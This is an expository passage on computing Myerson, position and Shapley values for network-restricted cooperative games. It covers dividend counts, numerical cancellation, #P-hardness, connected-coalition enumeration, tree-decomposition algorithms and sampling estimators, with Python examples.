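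Stars have so many connected coalitions because the hub forms a connected coalition with any set of leaves. In any network, a player with d links belongs to at least 2ᵈ connected coalitions, so one player with 30 links gives more than a billion. A network can also have many connected coalitions when no player has many links. No player on a ladder has more than three, but on a long ladder each new rung multiplies the number of connected coalitions by about 2.4. *The average order of a connected vertex set in K_m × P_n* (Ma and Ren, 2026) gives a formula for ladders that yields about 159 million connected coalitions for 40 players, compared with 820 for a path of the same size.

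Ma and Ren also cover the two matched groups of ten, where the connected coalitions can be counted directly. Each group has 1,023 coalitions of its own, all connected. A coalition with members in both groups is connected exactly when it contains both players of some matched pair. Each of the ten pairs can contribute neither player, either one or both, which gives 4¹⁰ combinations, and 3¹⁰ of these contain no complete pair. The total is 2 × 1,023 + 4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 991,573, or about 95% of all coalitions. The same network had 20 dividends in the licensing game.

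If two parts of a network meet in a single player, one can count each part separately. Suppose the parts have N₁ and N₂ connected coalitions, of which a and b contain the shared player. The whole network then has

N₁ + N₂ − a − b + ab

connected coalitions. Those with the shared player combine one coalition from each part, and the others lie entirely within one part.

Even a sparse network can have too many connected coalitions for exact computation. Skibski and colleagues analyse a network of 36 people with 64 links, in which only 0.6% of the coalitions are connected. But 36 people can form almost 69 billion coalitions (their paper gives 6 billion), so about 400 million are connected. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) considers exact computation infeasible for much of social network analysis for this reason. By contrast, *Supermodular Games on Social Networks*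 (Igarashi, 2017) notes that paths and cycles have few enough connected coalitions for efficient computation.

### Connected coalitions with zero dividends

The number of connected coalitions is only an upper limit on the number of nonzero dividends. The actual number depends on the game as well as the graph.

On a tree, each dividend of the original game moves to a single connected coalition, so restricting the game cannot create more nonzero dividends than it started with. Suppose 20 players gain 1 from every pair that can communicate. The original game has 190 nonzero dividends, one for each pair. On a path, each of them moves to the stretch between the two players, and there are still 190. On a star there are also 190, for the 19 pairs of the hub and a leaf and the 171 groups of the hub and two leaves. More than half a million other connected coalitions have a dividend of zero. (The star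 is difficult only if the original game is complicated, and Igarashi proves that the Myerson value can then be hard to compute.)

Closing the path into a ring raises the number of dividends from 190 to 361. As in the earlier example of a four-player ring, the gain of two players who are not neighbours now produces a dividend of 1 for each of the two stretches between them and −1 for the grand coalition. Every stretch of 2 to 19 players has a dividend of 1, which gives 360 dividends, and the grand coalition has a dividend of −170. Once enough links are added that every pair of players is directly linked, the restricted game is the same as the original game, and the number of dividends returns to 190.

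The number of dividends can rise and then fall as links are added. Alternative routes between players who need each other increase the number, but a direct link between those players makes the routes irrelevant.

### Many intermediaries

Players s and t can together gain 1, but they are not linked to each other. There are k intermediaries, each linked only to s and t. A coalition earns 1 if it contains s, t and at least one intermediary.

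By inclusion–exclusion, s and t together with any non-empty set of intermediaries have a dividend of 1 if the number of intermediaries in the set is odd and −1 if it is even. With k intermediaries, there are 2ᵏ − 1 of these dividends. Linking a new intermediary to s creates no dividend, but then linking it to t roughly doubles the number.

The potential is

P = 1/2 − 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)]

This follows from comparing the game with u_st, whose potential is 1/2. The two games differ only in the worth of the coalition {s, t}, which is 1 in u_st and 0 here. With k + 2 players, a two-player coalition has weight 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)] in the potential, so the potential here is 1/2 − 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)].

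If either s or t is missing, nobody earns anything and the potential is zero, so each of these two players gets P. Removing one of the k intermediaries lowers the potential by 2/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)].

| Intermediaries | Nonzero dividends | Payoff of s and of t | Payoff of each intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 65/132 | 1/660 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 115/231 | 1/4,620 |

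The second row is the ring of four players from the discussion of graphs with cycles.

Now s and t form a direct link. This adds one connected coalition, the pair itself. The pair no longer needs an intermediary, so the restricted game becomes u_st. It has a single nonzero dividend, and s and t get 1/2 each. With 20 intermediaries, this link reduces the number of nonzero dividends from 1,048,575 to 1.

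### Links as players

The position value behaves differently because a new link is a new player in the link game. The dividend of a set of links depends only on that set and its subsets, so adding a link leaves the existing dividends unchanged and can only add new ones.

Adding links can also add many dividends. With m links, there are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets of links. Ten players who are all linked to one another form 1,023 coalitions, but their 45 links form about 3.5 × 10¹³ non-empty sets. At a million sets a second, it would take more than a year to go through them.

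Adding the direct link between s and t greatly simplified Myerson's restricted game, but it complicates the link game. Without the direct link, there are k routes with two links each, and every non-empty set of routes has a nonzero dividend. The direct link adds one more route, so with ten intermediaries the number of nonzero dividends rises from 1,023 to 2,047.

We can still solve both cases by symmetry. Without the direct link, all 2k links have the same role, so each has a value of 1/(2k). Players s and t get 1/4 each, and every intermediary gets 1/(2k). With the direct link, we only need to compute that link's value. Suppose each link arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If the direct link arrives at time x, a given two-link route is still incomplete with probability 1 − x². The direct link adds 1 if all k routes are incomplete, so its value is the integral of (1 − x²)ᵏ from 0 to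 1. For k = 10 this is about 0.270. The other 20 links share the remaining 0.730 equally, at about 0.0365 each. Players s and t get about 0.318 each, and each intermediary gets 0.0365.

On a tree, the link game has no more dividends to compute than the restricted game, because exactly one set of links connects each connected coalition of two or more players. With cycles, the two counts can differ greatly. *Cut and pendant vertices and the number of connected induced subgraphs* (2019) notes that a graph with more connected subgraphs than another can still have fewer connected coalitions. For example, suppose seven of 20 players are all linked to one another and the other 13 form a line attached to one of the seven. The formula for networks that meet in one player gives 127 + 105 − 64 − 14 + 64 × 14 = 1,050 connected coalitions, but 1,866,256 sets of links can connect the seven fully linked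 players alone. A star with 20 players has 524,307 connected coalitions and only 524,287 sets of links. The star therefore looks harder than the other network for computing the Myerson value, but easier for the position value.

### Cancellation

Grouping dividends by size avoids listing them one at a time. If k firms share an outside neighbour with βw = 1, there are C(k − 1, t − 1) coalitions of size t that contain a given firm, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b players out of a. Each gives the firm 1/t or −1/t. The firm's payoff is

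Σ (−1)^(t+1) C(k − 1, t − 1)/t, summed over t from 1 to k

This sum has k terms instead of 2ᵏ⁻¹. Each term equals C(k, t)/k apart from its sign, and the alternating sum of the C(k, t) from t = 1 to k is 1, so the total is 1/k.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) uses a more general identity to prove the dividend formula for the Shapley value:

Σ (−1)ʲ C(m, j)/(j + l + 1) = l! m!/(l + m + 1)!, summed over j from 0 to m

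This equals the payoff of 1/k when l = 0 and m = k − 1, and the 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)] in the potential for the intermediaries when l = 1 and m = k.

The algebra is exact, but a computer that adds up the terms in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can get a meaningless answer. The terms are huge, and nearly all of them has to cancel. Double precision, the usual format, stores about 16 significant digits. The last column shows the distance between neighbouring numbers that it can represent near the largest term:

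| k | Correct sum | Largest term | Distance between numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 9,238 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 30 | 0.033 | 5.2 million | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 0.025 | 3.4 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2.5 trillion | 0.0005 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.25 |

At k = 60, rounding a single term can cause an error of 0.125, more than seven times the correct answer, which leaves no reliable digits in the result. The intermediaries' payoffs are even smaller, so a program that adds up their shares this way loses nearly all its accuracy by about k = 45.

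Exact fractions avoid the problem:

```python
from fractions import Fraction
from math import comb

def share(k):                   # one firm's share of a worth of 1
    return sum(Fraction((-1)**(t + 1) * comb(k - 1, t - 1), t)
               for t in range(1, k + 1))
```

This returns exactly 1/60 for k = 60. Changing `Fraction(a, t)` to `a / t` gives the unreliable version. Fractions do not help if the worths are rounded measurements, because the data already contain the errors.

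### Warning signs and remedies

Three quick checks can show in advance that the dividends will cause trouble:

- Compute the nonzero dividends for a few small versions of the network. If their number roughly doubles with each player or link, it will pass a billion after about 30 additions.
- Count how many players can replace one another, either as neighbours of the same outside firm or as intermediaries on parallel routes.
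- Add up the absolute values of a player's shares and divide by the player's payoff. Each factor of ten in this ratio can cost one decimal digit. For k firms with a shared neighbour the ratio is 2ᵏ − 1, so 20 firms can lose about six digits out of 16.

When players can replace one another, the dual game is often the best remedy, as it was in the licensing game. It also works for the intermediaries, where a coalition in the dual game earns 1 if its departure would separate s from t. This happens if it contains s, or t, or the set K of all the intermediaries. Inclusion–exclusion then gives

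u_s + u_t + u_K − u_st − u_sK − u_tK + u_stK

where u_sK is the unanimity game of s and all the intermediaries, and so on. There are seven dividends however large k is. Player s gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2), which is the same as before.

The dual game can also have more dividends than the restricted game. Suppose s and t can communicate only through a line of ten intermediaries. The restricted game has one dividend, for all 12 players. In the dual game, any one of the 12 can break the connection, so there are 4,095 dividends.

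Many networks combine the two patterns. Suppose player 1 reaches player 4 through any one of k intermediaries, player 4 reaches player 7 through any one of k others, and only players 1 and 7 together create a gain. The restricted game has (2ᵏ − 1)² nonzero dividends. The dual game has 31, because there are five minimal ways to break the connection: removing player 1, 4 or 7, or removing all the intermediaries at one of the two stages. With k = 2, the restricted game has only nine dividends, so it is easier to use. With k = 10, it has 1,046,529, while the dual game still has 31. A good rule is to use the restricted game when there are fewer minimal routes than minimal sets of players whose departure breaks every route, and the dual game when there are more.

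A formula for the potential avoids computing dividends, but it saves work only if it is easy to evaluate. *Shapley Meets Tutte* (2026) studies how to divide the profits of a connection network among the owners of its parts. It shows that the potential and the Shapley values of the resulting game are evaluations of the Potts partition function, also known as the multivariable Tutte polynomial. This polynomial is a sum over all sets of links, so evaluating it term by term for a network with 45 links means going through the same 3.5 × 10¹³ sets as computing every dividend of the link game.

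## Algorithms to use when neither method is practical

Some network games have too many nonzero dividends to list and no usable formula for the potential. For these games, one can still avoid going through all 2ⁿ coalitions by visiting only the connected ones, by grouping coalitions that behave alike and counting each group at once, or by estimating the payoffs from random orders of arrival. The first two methods give exact payoffs but work only on some networks. Estimating from random orders gives approximate payoffs on any network.

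### What #P-hardness means

In many problems, the task is to decide whether a solution exists, such as whether any numbers on a list add up to 5. In the corresponding problem in the class #P (read "sharp P"), the task is to count the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in #P. No one has found such a method, and most researchers believe that none exists.

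A small voting game shows how a Shapley value can encode a count. Suppose we want to count the pairs of numbers from 1, 2, 3 and 4 that add up to 5. We add 10 to each number and give four players the resulting weights, 11, 12, 13 and 14. A fifth player has weight 1, and a coalition earns 1 if its total weight is at least 26. If the players arrive in random order, the fifth makes a difference only when those before it weigh exactly 25. A single player weighs too little and three weigh too much, so only the pairs 11 + 14 and 12 + 13 qualify. The probability that a given pair, and no one else, arrives before the fifth player is 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30. The fifth player's Shapley value is therefore 2/30, and multiplying it by 30 gives the number of pairs.

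The same construction works for longer lists and larger groups, so a fast method for weighted voting games would solve a #P-hard counting problem. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) similarly describes the usual proof of hardness as computing the Shapley values of several related games and recovering a count from them.

The Shapley value of the voting game can be hard to compute even though five weights and a quota describe the whole game. This difficulty is different from having to read every worth of an arbitrary game. On a complete graph the Myerson value equals the Shapley value, so it is just as hard to compute for voting games.

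Computing the Shapley value of connectivity games is #P-hard, even though the graph alone describes them. In the basic version, a coalition earns 1 if it is connected and has at least two members, and 0 otherwise. In the weighted version, a connected coalition earns the sum of its members' weights. Van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers (2022), in *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs*, credit the hardness proof for the basic version to a 2013 paper, *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games*.

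It is easy to confuse these games with Myerson's restricted game, in which a disconnected coalition still earns the sum of its components' worths. For four players in a line, with every connected coalition of two or more worth 1, the payoffs are:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the connectivity game | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Myerson value | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

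If player 1 joins players 3 and 4, the coalition is no longer connected, so its worth falls from 1 to 0 in the connectivity game but stays at 1 in Myerson's game.

The difference matters in applications. Skibski and colleagues compared the two rules on their network of 36 people connected to the September 11 attacks, with each person weighted by outside intelligence about them. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the six highest-ranked people in more than 80% of trials with the Myerson value but only 3% with the connectivity game, so the intelligence had almost no effect on the connectivity game's top six.

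Shapley values can also be hard to compute when the potential has a formula. The connection-network game in *Shapley Meets Tutte* has such a formula, but the paper reports no efficient way to compute even the worth of the grand coalition. It suggests treating the Shapley values as claims on the actual profit, which the owners would know from their accounts. This still requires computing those values, and evaluating the Tutte polynomial is #P-hard for most values of its variables.

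Hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy. Some classes of games avoid this worst-case growth. In *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026), the links into each player produce a chain of unanimity games, each on a larger coalition than the one before, which leads to formulas that can be evaluated in polynomial time.

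### Visiting each connected coalition once

To apply Bilbao's formula for the Myerson value, an algorithm needs to list every connected coalition once, together with its outside neighbours.

Skibski and colleagues do this by depth-first search, starting from one player and following links outwards. Whenever the search reaches a new player, it splits into two branches, one that includes the player and one that permanently excludes them. To avoid repetition, a search that starts from player i excludes all players with lower numbers.

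On the path 1–2–3, the search from player 1 first includes or excludes player 2. If it includes player 2, it then includes or excludes player 3, which gives the coalitions 123 and 12. If it excludes player 2, it gives only the coalition 1. The search from player 2 gives 23 and 2, and the search from player 3 gives 3.

The following program uses the same include-or-exclude rule but decides about the neighbours in a simpler order:

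```python
from fractions import Fraction
from math import factorial

def myerson(nbr, v):            # nbr[i]: neighbours of i in binary digits
    n = len(nbr)
    pay = [Fraction(0)] * n

    def visit(S, out, near):    # near: everyone linked to a member of S
        new = near & ~S & ~out
        if new:
            u = new & -new      # decide about one more neighbour
            visit(S | u, out, near | nbr[u.bit_length() - 1])
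            visit(S, out | u, near)
            return
        border = near & ~S      # the outside neighbours
        s, m = bin(S).count("1"), bin(border).count("1")
        w = v(S) * Fraction(factorial(s - 1) * factorial(m),
                            factorial(s + m))
        for i in range(n):
            if S & (1 << i):
                pay[i] += w
            elif border & (1 << i):
                pay[i] -= w * s / m

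    for i in range(n):
        visit(1 << i, (1 << i) - 1, nbr[i])
    return pay
```

The function `v` returns the worth of a connected coalition. For the workshop game on the path, the program returns 50, 50 and 20. It makes fewer than two calls to `visit` per connected coalition, because each call either finishes a coalition or makes two more calls.

The original algorithm examines each link at most twice per coalition, so its running time grows with the number of connected coalitions times the number of links, assuming that looking up a worth takes constant time. Tarkowski and colleagues point out that this bound is hard to improve for arbitrary worths, because any method has to read all of them and find each coalition's neighbours.

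The search needs little memory because it keeps only the current coalition and the running payoffs. The earlier recursion for the potential also visits only connected coalitions, but it stores a number for each one. With 400 million connected coalitions, the recursion could run out of memory long before its running time became impractical.

In 2014, Skibski and colleagues timed the listing step on random networks in which a few players have many links. With 30 players, it took 67 seconds on average, compared with 161 seconds for the fastest earlier method. These times are now old, but if each new player doubles the number of connected coalitions, even a computer 30 times faster can handle only about five more players.

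Random sampling can estimate the number of connected coalitions before the full search starts. Each sample follows a single branch from player i, including or excluding each new neighbour with equal probability, and records 2ᵈ if the branch ends after d decisions. The average over many samples estimates the number of coalitions in the search from i. From player 1 on the path, a random branch ends after one or two decisions with equal probability, so the expected value is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, the correct number. On irregular networks a few rare branches can dominate the average, so a low estimate from a small number of samples is unreliable.

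*Signed Graph Games* (Skibski, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) extends the search to networks where some links connect enemies, who cannot be in the same feasible coalition. The search excludes a player's enemies as soon as that player joins. The paper also gives an algorithm for the Owen value on a graph. To compute one player's payoff, the algorithm merges each of the other unions into a single node and searches the smaller graph. In the workshop game on the path with the unions {1,2} and {3}, merging players 1 and 2 leaves two nodes for player 3's computation. The merged node earns 60 alone and 120 with player 3, so player 3 gets (0 + 60)/2 = 30, as before. The method requires every union to be feasible by itself, so it does not apply to a union such as {1,3} on this path.

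### Grouping coalitions with a tree decomposition

A star with 29 leaves has more than 500 million connected coalitions, but they are very similar. If a coalition's worth depends only on its size or on a sum of weights, we can count the coalitions in groups instead of visiting them one at a time. Van der Zanden and colleagues do this for connectivity games.

The method uses a tree decomposition, which arranges small sets of players, called bags, as the nodes of a tree. Every player must be in at least one bag, and every two linked players must be together in at least one bag. The bags that contain a given player must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width possible. A tree has treewidth 1, a cycle or a long ladder has treewidth 2, and a complete graph on n players has treewidth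 n − 1. For the ring with links 12, 23, 34 and 14, the bags {1,2,3} and {1,3,4} give a width of 2.

A bag separates the players on one side of the tree from those on the other. Suppose we have built part of a coalition from the players on one side. To know how it can continue, we need to know only

- which members of the bag belong to it
- which of those members it already connects to one another
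- how many players it has in total

The algorithm stores the number and total weight of the partial coalitions that share each combination of these facts. On the ring, for example, a partial coalition may contain players 1 and 3 before they are connected, because player 4 could connect them later.

The algorithm then works through the tree from its ends to a chosen root, using four operations:

1. At an end of the tree, the bag has one player, who is either in the coalition or not.
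2. When a player enters the bag, each group of partial coalitions produces one group with that player and one without. If the player joins, the algorithm connects the player to any linked members.
3. When a player leaves the bag, the algorithm discards partial coalitions in which this cuts off one part from the rest.
4. When two branches with the same bag meet, it combines groups that agree on which bag members belong. It multiplies their counts, adds their sizes, and subtracts the shared members so as not to count them twice.

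On a line, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Moving along four players from left to right gives these numbers of connected coalitions, starting with size 1:

| Latest player | Coalitions with this player | Coalitions without this player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

A coalition that includes the latest player is either that player alone or a coalition containing the previous player, with the latest player added. The coalitions without the latest player are all those in the row above.

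The last row alone gives player 4's payoff in the basic connectivity game. The payoff is a sum over k, the number of players who arrive before player 4. Each term is k!(n − k − 1)!/n! times the difference between the total worth of the connected coalitions of size k + 1 with player 4 and the total worth of those of size k without player 4. Single players earn nothing, so the payoff is (1 − 0)/12 + (1 − 2)/12 + (1 − 1)/4 = 0, as in the earlier table.

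For a graph with n players and treewidth w, the running time is 2^O(w log w) × n⁴ log n, so the exponential part depends only on w. Finding all players' payoffs stays within this bound because the algorithm reuses its tables for different roots. The counts can be very large, so a program should store them as exact integers.

Van der Zanden and colleagues report these times for computing all the payoffs, excluding the time needed to find a tree decomposition:

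| Network | Players | Links | Treewidth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal gangs | 29 | 75 | 6 | 0.4 seconds |
| Members of Italian gangs | 65 | 113 | 3 | 0.6 seconds |
| September 11 network | 69 | 163 | 8 | 5.3 seconds |
| Islamic State members in Europe | 77 | 274 | 13 | 39 seconds |
| Drug users | 193 | 273 | 8 | 2 minutes |
| Benchmark 070 | 106 | 399 | 10 | 50 seconds |
| Benchmark 028 | 139 | 202 | 7 | 38 minutes |
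| Benchmark 012 | 572 | 662 | 5 | 29 minutes |
| Benchmark 023 | 990 | 1,258 | 6 | 8.4 hours |

For the September 11 network, an earlier study had used 10,000 random orders, which took five minutes and gave only approximate payoffs.

Treewidth does not fully predict the running time. Benchmark 028 took about 45 times as long as benchmark 070, although its treewidth is lower and it has only 33 more players. This may be because benchmark 070 has more links. Two linked players in the same coalition are always connected, so there are fewer combinations to store for a bag with many links.

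The method fails when the treewidth is too high. Van der Zanden and colleagues could not solve a terrorist network with only 79 players, because its treewidth is at least 19. A group of k players who are all linked to one another forces the treewidth to be at least k − 1, so the method will probably fail on a network that contains a large group of this kind. Finding a decomposition of the smallest width is NP-hard, but existing programs find good ones for many practical networks, so it makes sense to run one of these programs first and check the width.

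The worths must also have a suitable form, because the algorithm cannot group coalitions of the same size if their worths can be unrelated. For the Myerson value, it would also have to record the number of outside neighbours, since the weights depend on it. This makes the tables larger but does not change the basic approach. The 2020 paper by Skibski and colleagues cites algorithms for the Myerson value of weighted voting games on trees and on graphs of bounded treewidth. These algorithms are fast only when the voting weights are small numbers, so they don't contradict the hardness of these games.

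### Estimating the Myerson value by sampling

Sampling needs no special structure in the graph or the worths. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Put the players in a random order and let them arrive one at a time.
2. When a player arrives, merge the components that the player connects. The player's contribution is the worth of the new component minus the worths of the components that it replaced.
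3. Repeat with new orders, and average each player's contributions.

Each order requires computing at most n new worths. The contributions always add up to the total worth of the graph's components, so checking the total does not test the accuracy of the individual payoffs.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of orders that is sufficient. If a player's contributions lie within a range of length r, the estimate is within ε of the correct payoff with probability at least 1 − δ after

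m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders. In the workshop game on the path, player 1 contributes between 0 and 120. To be within 1 of the correct payoff with 95% probability, 26,560 orders are enough. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

*Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* derives this formula but then gives much smaller sample sizes, calculated with a cube root, because its later derivation divides by the sample size twice. In the example, the cube-root formula would require only 30 orders, which would leave a typical error of about 10.

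The range r must be computed from the restricted game, because restricting communication to a graph can make marginal contributions larger. The same paper gives the example of a five-player star in which a connected coalition of s players is worth s². If everyone could communicate directly, the last player to arrive would add 25 − 16 = 9. On the star, the hub adds 25 − 4 = 21 if it arrives last, because the four leaves are worth only 1 each without it.

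The paper compares three ways of sampling:

- **Random coalitions by size.** Choose a size at random, then a coalition of that size, and compute each player's contribution to it. This is equivalent to sampling orders for each player.
- **A hybrid method.** Compute the contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly, and sample only those in between.
- **Connected coalitions.** Draw from all non-empty coalitions with equal probability, discard the disconnected ones, and apply the weights for the Myerson value to the rest.

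The hybrid method can save a lot of work when the extreme contributions are large. In the workshop game on the path, player 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 120 to the coalition of players 2 and 3. Each case has probability 1/3, so together they contribute exactly 40 to the payoff. Only player 1's contributions to single-player coalitions need sampling. These are 60 or 0 and have a total weight of 1/3, so the sampled part ranges from 0 to 20, and 738 samples are enough instead of 26,560. With more players, the two extreme cases have less weight, so the saving is usually smaller.

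The paper tested the methods on games with 15 players, which are small enough to compute the exact payoffs. It measured error as the sum of all players' absolute errors and reported the results only in plots. The hybrid method was the most accurate. Sampling connected coalitions was the least accurate, even when given the same running time, although each sample takes little computation. This method is especially unsuitable for sparse networks. On a line of 30 players, a million random coalitions would include fewer than one connected coalition on average.

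All of these methods have difficulty estimating small payoffs. In the earlier game with 20 intermediaries between s and t, each intermediary adds 1 in one out of 4,620 orders and nothing otherwise. After 1,000 orders, there is an 80% chance that the estimate for a given intermediary is still zero. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 462,000 orders. The standard error is estimated as the standard deviation of the observed contributions divided by √m, so it is also zero while all of those contributions are zero and can't be used to detect the problem early.

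Some games allow a guarantee on the relative error. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) provides one for games in which players save money by sharing connections to a common source. The required number of sampled orders is polynomial, growing roughly with the sixth power of the number of players. For ten players and a relative error of 10%, the bound exceeds 32 million orders, although only 3.6 million different orders exist. The bound is therefore not a practical sample size for small games.

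### Local effects and grouped dividends

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) explains a neural network's prediction by treating the nodes of a graph as players and the prediction as the worth. Each layer passes information along one link, so a coalition has a zero dividend unless all its members can affect the result for the same node. For a molecule with 30 atoms, this reduced the number of model evaluations from about a billion to 7,693. The method requires the model to combine the results for the nodes linearly, and it can become impractical for dense graphs or models with many layers.

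Another approach adds up a player's dividends by coalition size and uses the totals as the coefficients of a polynomial. For player 1 in the workshop game on the path, the dividends are 60 for a pair and 60 for all three players, so the polynomial is 60t + 60t². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 30 + 20 = 50, the player's Myerson value. With n players, the polynomial has at most n coefficients, so its values at n points determine it, however many dividends there are.

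This saves work only if there is a fast way to evaluate the polynomial. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) do this with tensor networks, which represent a large table of worths as a product of many small ones. In *TN-SHAP-G* the tensor network is a surrogate for the original game, so the payoffs are only as accurate as the approximation. One should compare the surrogate's worths with the true ones on coalitions not used to fit it.
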